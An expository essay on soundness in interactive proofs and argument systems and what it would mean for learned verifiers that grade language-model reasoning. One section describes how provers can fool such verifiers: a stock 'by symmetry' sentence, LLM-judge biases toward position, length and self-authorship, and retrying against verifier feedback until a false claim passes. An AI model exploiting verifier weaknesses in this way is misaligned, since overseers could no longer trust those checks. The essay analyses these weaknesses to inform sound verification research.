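# Soundness against all provers and against bounded provers as models for learned verifiers

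## Interactive proofs and learned verifiers

An interactive proof is a procedure in which one party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true. The two exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier has much less computing power than the prover and no reason to trust it. The definition goes back to *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) and belongs to computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require.

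AI researchers have taken up the idea because language models now produce the same division of work. A model writes a long argument that its user could not have written, and a weaker party has to judge it. The judge is often another model, called a learned verifier, that has been trained on data to accept or reject arguments. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes learned verifiers as an integral part of the systems that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

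The theory's central guarantee is soundness, which limits how often a verifier accepts a false claim. The strong form holds against every possible prover, and the weaker form holds only against provers with limited computation. Both forms have exact definitions and known protocols that achieve them for verifiers built by hand, but it is much less clear what either would mean for a learned verifier.

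### Claims, provers and verifiers

Complexity theory treats a claim as a statement that a string x, which encodes the object under discussion, belongs to a set L. The set might contain all composite numbers, or all pairs of a program and a specification that the program meets.

A prover is honest if it follows the protocol and cheating otherwise. The verifier is a fixed algorithm that a cheating prover may know in full, but the prover does not know the outcomes of the verifier's private random choices, called coin tosses. The verifier must also be efficient, which by convention means that it runs in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length n, a verifier that takes n³ steps is efficient and one that takes 2ⁿ steps is not; at n = 100, these are a million steps and about 10³⁰ steps. Goldreich (2007), in *Probabilistic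 Proof Systems*, measures this time against the length of the claim, so a prover cannot give the verifier more time by sending a longer proof.

The simplest case is a written proof. To show that 91 is composite, the prover sends the factor 7 and the verifier divides. This takes one message and involves no randomness or chance of error. Claims with short written proofs of this sort make up the class NP. An interactive proof adds questions from the verifier and coin tosses, and it needs both. If the verifier tosses no coins, the prover can work out every question in advance and send all the answers in one message, which is a written proof.

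Goldreich shows that an interactive proof can go beyond written proofs only if the verifier has some chance of accepting a false claim. If no sequence of coin tosses could lead the verifier to accept a false claim, then a single accepting conversation, written down with the coin tosses that produced it, would already prove the claim.

### Completeness and soundness

Write ⟨P, V⟩(x) for the verdict of the verifier V after it has exchanged messages with the prover P about x. Two conditions make this exchange a proof system:

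- Completeness: there is a prover P such that, for every x ∈ L, Pr[⟨P, V⟩(x) = accept] ≥ c.
- Soundness: for every x ∉ L and every prover P′, Pr[⟨P′, V⟩(x) = accept] ≤ s.

The number c should be close to 1, and s well below it. Goldreich sets c = 1 and s = 1/2.

The soundness condition requires that, for every false claim and every prover strategy, the verifier accepts with probability at most s. The strategy may be chosen with full knowledge of the claim and the verifier's algorithm. The probability is over the verifier's coin tosses alone, and the condition assumes no distribution over claims and no typical prover. A cheating prover gains nothing by tossing coins of its own, because its average success over those coins cannot exceed its success with the best outcome, and the condition already covers the strategy that always uses that outcome. The soundness error is the largest probability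 with which any cheating prover makes the verifier accept any false claim.

Completeness requires much less than soundness, since only one good prover has to succeed, and only on true claims. Without completeness, soundness would be trivial to achieve, because a verifier that rejects every claim never accepts a false one.

The exact value of s is unimportant because the protocol can be repeated. If the verifier runs it k times with fresh coins and accepts only if every run accepts, the soundness error falls from s to at most sᵏ. When c = 1, completeness stays at 1. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover's program, or even know it, as long as it can trust the randomness of its own coins.

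### An example: two graphs that differ

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one turns its lines into exactly the lines of the other. To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, the prover sends the renaming. Proving that they are not is harder, because every renaming has to fail, and for 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them. Nobody knows a kind of short written proof that works for all non-isomorphic pairs.

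*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) gave an interactive proof instead. Goldreich's primer explains the idea with a tasting. Athena claims that nectar from the new jars tastes different from nectar from the old ones, and Zeus has a hundred glasses poured, each from a randomly chosen jar. If she correctly names the source of every glass, she can taste a difference. One round with graphs G₀ and G₁ runs as follows.

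1. The verifier tosses a secret coin b, which is 0 or 1, picks a random renaming of the points, applies it to G_b and sends the resulting graph H to the prover.
2. The prover replies with a guess b′.
3. The verifier accepts the round if b′ = b.

If the two graphs are not isomorphic, H is isomorphic to exactly one of them. A prover with enough computing power can find out which by trying every renaming, so it always answers correctly. Completeness therefore holds with c = 1.

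Now suppose the claim is false, so the graphs are isomorphic. For example, on three points, let G₀ have the single line 1–2 and G₁ the single line 2–3. A random renaming turns either graph into the line 1–2, 1–3 or 2–3, each with probability 1/3, so a prover that receives the line 1–3 learns nothing about the coin. In general, some renaming turns G₀ into G₁, and following it with a uniformly random renaming gives a uniformly random renaming of G₀. Random copies of G₀ and G₁ therefore have the same distribution, so Pr[b = 1 | H] = 1/2 for every H the prover might receive. Any answer computed from H matches the coin with probability at most 1/2.

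Unlimited computing power does not help a cheating prover here, because H contains no information about b. A cheating prover passes all 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. In the version by Goldreich and colleagues, the verifier sends all the graphs in one message and the prover returns all its guesses in one reply, with the same bound. The bound depends on keeping the coin secret, since a prover that could see b would copy it. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses this protocol among others to test language models, therefore specifies that the prover's input does not include the verifier's random seed.

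### What a learned verifier is

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition that best fits this setting. Its verifier is a function h that takes a problem and a sequence of reasoning steps in ordinary language. It outputs YES if the last step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and NO otherwise. To check a whole reasoning trace (the written steps offered in support of an answer), one runs h on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The trace passes if every run gives YES; otherwise the first NO marks the faulty step. Process reward models, which score a solution step by step, work this way. Other learned verifiers take the whole argument at once and return a single verdict.

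Such a verifier resembles the verifier in an interactive proof, or at least one that checks written proofs, since it usually gets one text and asks no questions. The provers are less alike. In the theorem about graphs, the prover can follow any strategy. For a learned verifier, the prover is usually a particular language model, sometimes one that developers have trained together with the verifier, or a person who uses such a model. These provers are far from all-powerful. Shu and colleagues had language models try to prove true claims to verifier programs with a soundness error of at most 2⁻²³. On the 40 cases that needed several rounds of messages, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 21 on average and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra in about 9, whereas an unbounded prover would have convinced the verifier nearly every time.

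Randomness also plays a different role in learned verifiers. Many can run so that the same text always gets the same verdict. The soundness error is then either 0 or 1, and it is 1 if even one text makes the verifier accept a false claim. If the model samples its verdict, repeated runs may disagree. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured how often repeated samples were unanimous about the same proof, and for two open models the rate fell, though slowly, as the number of samples rose from one to seven. This randomness is noise in the grading, whereas the coin in the graph protocol is there to catch a cheating prover, and a short calculation gives the chance that it does. No similar calculation gives a minimum probability that a sampled verdict rejects a false claim, whatever text accompanies the claim.

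For some ordinary tasks, a soundness bound against any prover can be calculated. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule written by a language model has conflicts. The schedule must satisfy J requirements about speakers and rooms, and the organiser checks one of them, chosen uniformly at random, against fixed records. A schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J, however persuasive the model is. With 50 requirements, a bad schedule has less than a 2 per cent chance of passing 200 independent checks. The guarantee depends on the structure of the task, so it would still hold if the model changed. Most natural-language arguments have no such list of requirements to sample from.

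The meaning of "false" differs across these models. In the graph protocol, falsity is a mathematical fact. Zhang and colleagues assume a map that assigns true or false to every statement under review, which neither party can consult. In their 2025 paper, Balcan and colleagues assume a reference verifier h* whose verdicts are correct by definition. In *Verify to Amplify*, they let h* agree with an oracle, a black box that answers questions and might in practice be a human expert. A learned verifier can then be sound only relative to that expert's judgments, including any mistaken ones. Balcan and colleagues also point out that h* judges whether each step is legitimate, but not whether the steps together prove anything. A trace of true but irrelevant statements would therefore pass.

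### Why 99 per cent accuracy is not soundness

Developers usually report a learned verifier's accuracy on a test set. Suppose a verifier judges 10,000 reasoning traces, half of them faulty, and gets 9,900 right. All 100 errors occur because the verifier accepts any trace that handles one case of a problem and then adds "the other case follows by symmetry", whether or not any symmetry exists. The accuracy is 99 per cent because this sentence hides a gap in only 100 of the test traces.

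Suppose a prover defends the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0, which is false because n = 40 gives 41 × 41. The prover writes a few harmless lines about even n and adds the sentence about symmetry, and the verifier accepts every time. The same trick works for any false claim with two cases, so the soundness error is 1. A larger test set drawn in the same way would confirm the 99 per cent figure more precisely but would not change the soundness error.

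The two quantities differ in form. Test accuracy estimates an average over a distribution D of problems and texts:

Pr over (x, text) from D [the verdict is wrong] ≤ ε.

Soundness, for a verifier that takes a single text, bounds a maximum:

for every x ∉ L and every text, Pr[V accepts (x, text)] ≤ s.

A bound on average error limits the error on an individual case only in proportion to how often that case occurs. If a pair of problem and text has probability p under D, an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/p on that pair. With ε = 0.01 and p = 10⁻⁹, this limit is ten million, which is no constraint because an error probability cannot exceed 1. Nearly all possible texts are rarer than that, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces gives about 10⁹⁴⁰ texts of 200 pieces. A cheating prover needs only one text that the verifier wrongly accepts.

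*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) makes the same distinction for a verifier that checks code against a specification. Training for low expected loss, the usual practice in machine learning, gives a verifier that is probably right about unseen code, even if a prover can still find incorrect code that fools it. Training for low worst-case loss is meant to give a verifier that is hard to fool with any code. The flaw involving the sentence about symmetry is also plausible. Zhang and colleagues cite findings that language models used as judges agree well with human preferences overall but have biases a prover could exploit, favouring answers for their position, their length or having been written by the judging model.

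A reasoner can get a false claim accepted without intending to deceive the verifier. Balcan and colleagues (2025) describe a reasoner that uses the verifier's feedback to find which step failed, replaces that step, and tries again until something passes. If each attempt at a false claim had an independent 1 per cent chance of acceptance, the probability of at least one success in 300 attempts would be 95 per cent. Against the 20-round graph protocol, it would be below 0.03 per cent. The real situation is worse than the 95 per cent figure suggests, because the verifier's feedback steers the new traces away from the distribution on which the 1 per cent was measured.

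Some researchers therefore make no claim of soundness for such systems. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one language model question another, without training either further, and tested only whether the answers the questioner accepted were right more often than those it rejected. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, this difference largely disappeared.

Soundness may be too much to ask of a learned verifier. The definition covers every prover strategy, including those that no physical computer could carry out, whereas the texts that reach a learned verifier come from models and people with finite resources. A text that fools the verifier might exist, but none of them would ever find it. Cryptographers have long worked with a weaker guarantee in protocols called argument systems, whose soundness covers only provers with limited computation. Whether that standard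 is sensible for reasoning in natural language depends on which provers the guarantee must cover.

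## Statistical soundness: rejecting false claims from every possible prover

The strong form of soundness, which holds against every prover, is called statistical soundness. The graph protocol achieves it by hiding a coin toss from the prover, but that method only works for claims that two things differ. The sum-check protocol, which Goldreich (2017) credits to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, works for a far larger class of claims. Its verifier announces almost every coin toss, but too late for the prover to use it.

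### The sum-check protocol

Suppose a prover claims to know how many true-or-false settings of the variables make the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or x₃)" true. With three variables, the verifier could check all eight settings itself, but with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰.

The protocol starts by turning logic into arithmetic. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, replace "not a" by 1 − a, "a or b" by a + b − ab, and "and" by multiplication. The formula becomes

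P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₂ + x₂x₃).

P equals 1 at each setting that satisfies the formula and 0 at the others, so its sum over the eight settings is the number of satisfying settings, 4. P is also defined at points such as x₁ = 3, where the formula is not, and the verifier will ask about such points.

All arithmetic is modulo 13, so only the remainder after division by 13 matters. Division works as it does for fractions because 13 is prime, and different counts always have different remainders because 13 is larger than 8. No variable in P has a power above 2, so the verifier rejects any message of higher degree. An honest run goes as follows.

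1. The prover leaves x₁ open, adds up P over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, and sends the result, P₁(z) = 2z + 1. The verifier checks that P₁(0) + P₁(1) = 1 + 3 = 4, the claimed count. It then draws a random number from 0 to 12, say 3, announces it and computes P₁(3) = 7. What remains to prove is that P(3, x₂, x₃) adds up to 7 over the four settings of x₂ and x₃.
2. The prover sends P₂(z) = 2z² + 6z + 6, and the verifier checks that P₂(0) + P₂(1) = 6 + 14 = 20, which is 7 modulo 13. It draws 5 and computes P₂(5) = 86, which is 8. The two values of P(3, 5, x₃) should now add up to 8.
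3. The prover sends P₃(z) = 4z + 2, and P₃(0) + P₃(1) = 2 + 6 = 8, as required. The verifier draws 4 and computes P₃(4) = 18, which is 5.
4. The verifier works out P(3, 5, 4) from the formula. The factors are −7 and 16, or 6 and 3 modulo 13, and their product is 18, which is 5. The values match and the verifier accepts.

The verifier evaluated P at one point instead of eight. With 100 variables it would still evaluate P once, after 100 short rounds.

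Suppose a cheating prover claims that the count is 5. It can't send the true polynomial 2z + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 and the verifier would reject at once. It has to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. The table shows what happens when the prover lies as well as possible and the verifier uses the same random numbers as before.

| Round | True polynomial | Polynomial sent | Points where they agree | Number drawn | Value now claimed | True value |
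|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2z + 1 | z² + 3z + 7 | 4 and 8 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| 2 | 2z² + 6z + 6 | 3z² + 10z + 6 | 0 and 9 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 4z + 2 | z² + 10z + 8 | 1 and 6 | 4 | 12 | 5 |

Each polynomial the prover sent passed the check on its values at 0 and 1. If the verifier had drawn 4 or 8 in round 1, the remaining claim would have been true, and the prover could have won by answering honestly from then on. The verifier drew 3, so the prover had to defend a new false claim, that the remaining sum was 12 when it was 7. The draws in rounds 2 and 3 also left the prover with false claims. At the end, the verifier computed P(3, 5, 4) = 5, compared it with the claimed value of 12, and rejected.

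The prover's chance of escape depends on how often a false polynomial can agree with the true one. Suppose two different polynomials have degree at most d. Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most d that is not zero everywhere, and it equals zero exactly where the two agree. Each such point a contributes a factor (z − a) to the difference, and a polynomial of degree d has room for at most d such factors. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree on at most d points. A number drawn uniformly from q possibilities hits one of these points with probability at most d/q. With m variables there are m rounds, so

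soundness error ≤ m · d / q.

In the example, this bound is 3 · 2/13, or 46 per cent. The best cheating prover succeeds with probability 1 − (11/13)³, about 39 per cent. The guarantee is weak because the prime is so small. For a formula with 100 variables, degree 10 and the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, the bound is below 10⁻³⁵.

### Why no list of attacks is needed

The first check on the claim of 5 is passed by 169 polynomials of degree at most 2. For each number the verifier might draw there are again 169 passing replies, and then 169 more for each pair of numbers. Multiplying these choices together gives the prover more than 10⁴⁰⁷ strategies even in this small example, and the bound of 46 per cent holds for all of them. The derivation used only two facts, and neither depends on how the prover chooses its messages or how long it computes.

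The first is the structure of the claim, which spreads a small error to nearly every point the verifier could check. Without the polynomials, the prover could split its false count into the cases x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, and the verifier could check one at random. The true counts are 1 and 3, but a cheating prover would report 2 and 3, so that only one case was false, and would do the same at every later split. The verifier would catch it only by picking the false case all three times, which has probability 1/8. With 100 variables, the probability would be about 10⁻³⁰. But a false polynomial is wrong at 11 or more of the 13 points, and with a large prime, a random point almost always exposes the error.

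Soundness also requires the prover to commit to each polynomial before the verifier draws its random number. If the prover had known that the verifier would draw 3, it could have sent 5z² + 3z + 5 in round 1. This polynomial passes the check for a count of 5 and equals the true polynomial at 3, so the verifier would have gone on to accept the false count. The verifier doesn't need to keep the number secret after drawing it. Goldreich's primer points out that any claim with an interactive proof also has one in which the verifier reveals its random choices as it goes, so random questions are enough to check any claim that cleverly designed questions can check.

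The sum-check bound covers every possible attack, while a test of a learned verifier covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. But the bound requires the claim to be an explicit formula, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) notes that the classical results do not carry over to computations that consult an oracle.

### What a weak verifier can check

The example counted satisfying settings, so sum-check can also prove that no setting works, by proving that the count is zero. Nobody knows short written proofs for all claims of this kind. Shamir extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes many questions about games, such as whether the first player can win against every possible sequence of replies, choosing each move after seeing the previous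 reply.

Goldreich's primer sketches the extension. "There is" becomes a sum over 0 and 1, as before, and "for every" becomes a product. Each product can double the polynomial's degree, so 30 nested products can raise it to about a billion, which would make the prover's messages too long for the verifier to read. To prevent this, the formula is rewritten so that at most one "for every" comes between the place where a variable is introduced and any place where it is used. This keeps the degree below twice the formula's length. The numbers also become far too large to write down, so the verifier picks a random prime and both parties calculate modulo it.

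PSPACE is also the upper limit, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation, one at a time, and compute how often the best possible prover would succeed. So the class of problems with interactive proofs, IP, equals PSPACE, and a polynomial-time verifier can check claims that would probably take it exponential time to settle alone.

In the first round of sum-check, the honest prover has to add up P over all settings of the other variables, which takes more than 10²⁹ evaluations for 100 variables. No physical machine could do this, so the theorem by itself is of little use to someone who wants to check the work of a real computer.

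### Honest provers that run in polynomial time

*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) considers a weak device that hands a computation to a server and needs proof that the answer is right. The proof is useful only if checking it takes much less time than doing the computation and the server can produce it without a huge amount of extra work. A protocol is doubly-efficient if its honest prover runs in polynomial time and its verifier takes time roughly proportional to the length of the input.

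The computation takes the form of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates arranged in layers. Its size S is the number of gates, and its depth D is the number of layers, which is also the time the computation would take if all gates in a layer worked in parallel. The protocol starts with a claim about the output layer and uses sum-check to turn it into a claim about the layer below, and so on down to the input, which the verifier can read for itself. For an input of length n the costs are:

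- The honest prover's time is polynomial in S.
- The verifier's time is n times a polynomial in D and log S.
- The messages have a total length of D times a power of log S.
- The verifier always accepts an honest prover, and the soundness error is 1/2, which repetition lowers.

The verifier doesn't have time to read the whole circuit, so the circuit must be regular enough for a program with very little memory to generate. The verifier saves a great deal of work when the circuit's depth D is small, as it is when the computation splits into many parts that can run in parallel. The savings disappear if every step depends on the one before, because D is then close to the circuit's size S.

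Goldreich's survey gives a simpler case, in which a server claims that among 1,000 people there are no five who all know one another. Five names would prove that such a group exists, but there is no comparably short proof that none does. The claim can be written as a sum of 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ terms built from a low-degree polynomial, so sum-check applies. The server works through all the terms, while the verifier does roughly as much work as reading the list of who knows whom, which has about half a million entries. The survey also describes a protocol by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum that takes only a fixed number of rounds and handles computations that may be deep but need little memory.

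In all these protocols, only the honest prover is limited to polynomial time. Goldwasser and colleagues make no assumption about the computing power of a dishonest prover, so it would fail with the stated probability no matter how long it computed. Limiting the honest prover strengthens a theorem, because the protocol must work with less computation, but limiting the dishonest prover weakens it, because the guarantee then covers fewer possible cheaters.

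Doubly-efficient proofs can't extend what is computable in practice. As Goldreich observes, anyone could decide the claim by running both the honest prover and the verifier, so every problem with such a proof has a randomised polynomial-time algorithm. The verifier saves the difference in computation between solving the problem and checking the proof.

### Proof checkers and the absence of fooling texts

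A verifier that applies a fixed rule to a single text, without using randomness or asking the prover questions, is sound against every prover if and only if no text of any length makes it accept a false claim. If such a text existed, an unlimited prover could find it by searching through all texts in order.

Formal proof checkers are the standard example of soundness against every prover. Lecture notes from MIT describe a classical proof as a list of formulas that follow from axioms by rules of inference. The axioms are true and each rule leads only from true formulas to true formulas, so every line is true, including the last. This argument holds whether the proof was written by a mathematician or by a language model that has learned by trial and error what the checker accepts.

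Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, works on this principle. Users and their software tools can find a proof by any method, but a small program called the kernel decides whether to accept it. A Lean proof is a nested expression instead of a list, and the kernel checks it piece by piece against fixed rules. Anyone who relies on the verdict still has to trust three things.

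Soundness depends partly on the logic's axioms being consistent. If they contradicted one another, every statement would have a valid proof, including the false ones. Goldreich's primer notes that axioms are more accurately called "commonly agreed upon" than self-evident. Users can also add axioms, so a careful reader checks which ones a proof relies on.

The kernel's code, the compiler and the hardware also have to be correct. A single bug that makes the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction would let someone prove anything. This is a good reason to keep the kernel small and to run important proofs through a second checker written by other people.

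The formal statement is the third. The guarantee covers this statement, but the kernel can't check whether it matches the prose claim someone cares about. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0 is a theorem. Someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way would think Lean had accepted a falsehood, although the proof is valid for the statement as Lean defines it.

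A sound checker may also reject many true claims. It rejects any correct argument not written in its language, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements about whole numbers have no proof from a given set of axioms. A proof may be far longer than its claim, and the kernel's work grows with the proof's length.

### How short a proof can be

Interaction lets a weak verifier check claims with no known short written proof. Can it also shorten the proofs of claims that already have one? For example, the written proof that a formula with 10,000 variables can be satisfied is a satisfying setting, which is 10,000 bits long. Deciding such claims is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A shorter interactive proof would convince the verifier with far fewer bits, such as 50.

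*On the Complexity of Interactive Proof with Bounded Communication* (Goldreich and Håstad, 1997) shows why this is too much to hope for. For a fixed verifier and claim, all possible conversations form a tree that branches at every message. The value of a finished conversation is the probability that the verifier accepts it. The value at each earlier point is the average over the possible next messages if the verifier speaks next, and the maximum if the prover does. The value at the start is therefore the success rate of the best possible prover. It is at least 2/3 if the claim is true and at most 1/3 if the claim is false, so anyone who can compute it can decide the claim without a prover.

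If a whole conversation has at most c bits, the tree has at most about 2ᶜ⁺¹ branching points, which is two million for c = 20. The verifier may toss too many coins to list every outcome, but a random sample of about c · 2ᶜ outcomes gives a close enough estimate for all prover strategies at once. A randomised algorithm can therefore decide the claim in time 2ᵏᶜ times a polynomial in n, for some constant k. Goldreich and Håstad prove this without any assumption, but concluding that NP-complete problems have no short interactive proofs requires assuming that these problems have no fast randomised algorithms. If satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables, as many researchers believe, then the conversation can be shorter than the written setting of the variables by at most a constant factor.

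This bound counts the messages in both directions. But the prover's replies can be short even when the verifier's messages are long, and a single round of the graph protocol needs only a one-bit reply. Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002), in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover*, therefore count only the prover's bits. They show that if satisfiability had interactive proofs with very short replies, then the opposite claim, unsatisfiability, would have surprisingly good proofs too. In the table, b is the number of bits the prover sends and n is the length of the claim.

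| Suppose an NP-complete problem had interactive proofs with | Then | Assumption that rules this out |
|---|---|---|
| b proportional to log n, and no true claim ever rejected | the opposite claims would have short written proofs | NP ≠ coNP |
| b proportional to log n, in a fixed number of rounds | the opposite claims would have interactive proofs with a fixed number of rounds | the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse |
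| b a power of log n | the opposite claims would have proofs with a fixed number of rounds and only slightly more than polynomial cost | coNP has no such proofs |

The class coNP consists of claims whose negations have short proofs, such as the claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes above NP, each allowing one more alternation between "there is" and "for every" than the last. It collapses if some level contains all the higher ones. Nobody has proved any of these assumptions, but most complexity theorists would be very surprised if one were false.

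The tree calculation depends on soundness against every prover, because at each of the prover's turns it takes the best reply that exists, whether or not any real machine could find it. If soundness covered only provers with limited computation, the number at the root could be close to 1 even for a false claim, so computing it would no longer show whether the claim is true. The lower bound would then no longer apply, and much shorter proofs might be possible.

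## Computational soundness: false proofs that exist but are hard to find

An argument system only has to be sound against provers with limited computation. Conversations that would make the verifier accept a false claim may exist, as long as no feasible computation can find them. Brassard, Chaum and Crépeau (1988) gave an early example in *Minimum Disclosure Proofs of Knowledge*. Their prover commits to secret bits, which is meant to fix each bit while keeping it hidden, and later reveals the bits that the verifier asks for. In one version, every commitment has valid openings both as 0 and as 1. An honest prover knows only one of the two, and finding the other is as hard as factoring a large number, so the commitments bind only provers that can't factor that number.

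Brassard and Crépeau (1990) introduced the word "argument" in *Sorting out zero-knowledge* to distinguish such protocols from proofs. They applied it to any protocol in which the verifier's confidence depends on an assumption, even one about quantum physics. Here it refers only to protocols in which the assumption is about what a cheating prover can compute.

### The changed quantifier

Rothblum and Vadhan (2009), in *Are PCPs Inherent in Efficient Arguments?*, use a definition that differs from the statistical one in a single place. For a claim x of length n:

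- Statistical soundness: for every x ∉ L and every prover P′, Pr[⟨P′, V⟩(x) = accept] ≤ s.
- Computational soundness: for every x ∉ L and every prover P′ **of size at most f(n)**, Pr[⟨P′, V⟩(x) = accept] ≤ s.

The size of a prover is the number of gates in a circuit that carries out its strategy. This size limits both the prover's computing time and how much information it can have stored in advance. The function f is the maximum size allowed for an attacking prover.

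Most theorems cover all polynomial budgets at once by requiring every polynomial-size prover's chance of success to be negligible in a security parameter λ, which sets the length of keys and other cryptographic values. A function μ(λ) is negligible if, for every power c, it is smaller than 1/λᶜ once λ is large enough. For example, 2^−λ is negligible, but 1/λ¹⁰ is not. This definition suits attackers who can try repeatedly, because if one attempt has a negligible chance of success, so do λ³ attempts together.

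"Negligible" describes only what happens as λ grows. A cheating probability of 2^(1000−λ), capped at 1, is negligible, but it equals 1 for every λ up to 1,000. Someone using a particular protocol at a particular λ needs a numerical bound on the cheating probability.

Strauss (2026) explains in *On the Power of Computationally Sound Interactive Proofs of Proximity* why the honest prover needs a limit too. If it had unlimited power, the verifier could ignore the claim, ask the prover to factor a huge number and accept if the factors were right. The honest prover would always pass and every limited cheater would fail, so both conditions would hold, but the verifier would learn nothing about the claim. In an argument for an NP claim, the honest prover therefore starts with the written proof and does only polynomial work.

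### Kilian's protocol

Kilian's protocol convinces a verifier that a long written proof exists, although the verifier reads only a few positions of it. The protocol has to overcome two obstacles, which a small example shows. Suppose the claim is that the points of a graph can be coloured red, blue or green so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The written proof is a colouring. Instead of reading the whole colouring, the verifier picks one line at random and asks for the colours of its two ends.

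Take four points, each joined to the other three by a line. The claim is false because, with three colours, two of the points must share one. But a prover that hears the question before choosing its colours can always name two different ones. Even if it had to fix all its colours beforehand, it could get all but one of the six lines right. In a false claim about a graph with a million lines, there might be only one wrong line.

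A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) remedies rare errors by rewriting a proof as a longer string that a verifier can check at a few random positions. If the claim is true, some string passes every check, but if it is false, every string fails each check with probability at least 1/2, so 40 independent checks miss the error with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. *Universal Arguments and their Applications* (Barak and Goldreich, 2008) uses a PCP that contains the sum-check protocol, whose polynomials spread a small error to nearly every point. A PCP's soundness covers every possible string, so it needs no assumption about computation.

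The string is longer than the original proof, so sending it would defeat the purpose. Instead, the prover commits to it with a hash function h, which turns an input into a short value, here 256 bits long. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same value. A family of hash functions is collision-resistant if no limited algorithm, given a random member of the family, finds a collision with more than negligible probability.

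For the four colours c₁ to c₄, the prover computes a = h(c₁, c₂) and b = h(c₃, c₄), and sends the root h(a, b). To open point 3 later, it sends c₃, c₄ and a. The verifier computes b = h(c₃, c₄) and then checks that h(a, b) equals the root it received earlier. The same construction works for longer strings, with one more level each time the length doubles.

The full protocol, as Barak and Goldreich describe it, has four messages.

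1. The verifier draws a hash function at random from the family and sends its description. If the function were fixed in advance, a cheating prover might have a collision stored.
2. The prover writes out the PCP string, builds the tree and sends the root.
3. The verifier sends random coin tosses, which determine the positions it wants to see.
4. The prover opens those positions. The verifier accepts if every opening leads to the root and the opened values pass the PCP's check.

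A string of 2³⁰ bits, about a billion, gives a tree of 30 levels. One opening consists of 29 hash values and a neighbouring bit, just under a kilobyte in total. If the verifier queries 100 positions, it receives about 93 kilobytes, compared with 134 megabytes for the whole string.

### False openings and how to find them

A function that turns 512 bits into 256 sends an average of 2²⁵⁶ inputs to each output, so many collisions exist. An unlimited prover can use this to defend any false claim. It sends an arbitrary root, waits for the verifier's questions and picks values that will pass the PCP's check. Then it searches for hash values that connect those values to the root. In the tree of 30 levels, the prover can choose 29 hash values for each opening, and the result only has to match the 256 bits of the root. If h behaves like a random function, many solutions exist and the prover succeeds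 almost every time, so the soundness error against all provers is close to 1.

Sum-check also has conversations in which the verifier accepts a false claim, but only when its random draw lands on one of the few points where two polynomials agree. In Kilian's protocol, by contrast, nearly every question the verifier could ask has a false answer that the verifier would accept.

A limited prover has to find these answers, and Barak and Goldreich prove that this is as hard as finding collisions. Suppose a program gets a false claim accepted one time in ten. They turn that program into a collision finder as follows.

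1. Run the program until it sends the root, and save its state.
2. Pick a random position i in the string and draw two sets of coin tosses that both ask for i.
3. Restart the program from the saved state twice, once with each set.
4. If the two runs open i correctly but with different values, follow both paths down from the root to the place where they part.

In the colour example, suppose the program opens point 3 as red in one run and blue in the other. Both openings lead to the same root, so if the two runs used different pairs (a, b), those pairs are a collision. If they used the same pair, then h(red, c₄) and h(blue, c₄′) both equal b, which is a collision one level lower.

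The finder succeeds often enough because the PCP is sound. If the program nearly always gave the same value at nearly every position, its answers would form a fixed string that passed far more checks than any string can pass for a false claim. So it must give conflicting values at a considerable share of positions, and a random i has a fair chance of being one of them. Earlier analyses reassembled the whole string, which takes time proportional to its length. Barak and Goldreich look at one position at a time, so their finder stays fast even when the string is too long to reassemble. Someone who had the cheating program could rewind it in this way, though the verifier can't.

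### What a reduction adds

Such a conversion of any successful cheater into a solution to another problem is called a reduction. Like the statistical bound for sum-check, it covers strategies that nobody has thought of yet. Every failed attempt to find collisions therefore counts as evidence for the protocol, even if the cryptographers who made it didn't know about the protocol. Without the reduction, confidence in the protocol would rest on failed attempts to fool this one verifier, as it usually does for a learned verifier.

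Brassard and colleagues illustrate this with a prover, Peggy, who claims to have proved a theorem T. At the end, the verifier knows that she has "either a proof of T or hot results on integer factoring", whether or not factoring is hard. They add that if Peggy instead claims to have a fast factoring algorithm, the verifier needs no assumption.

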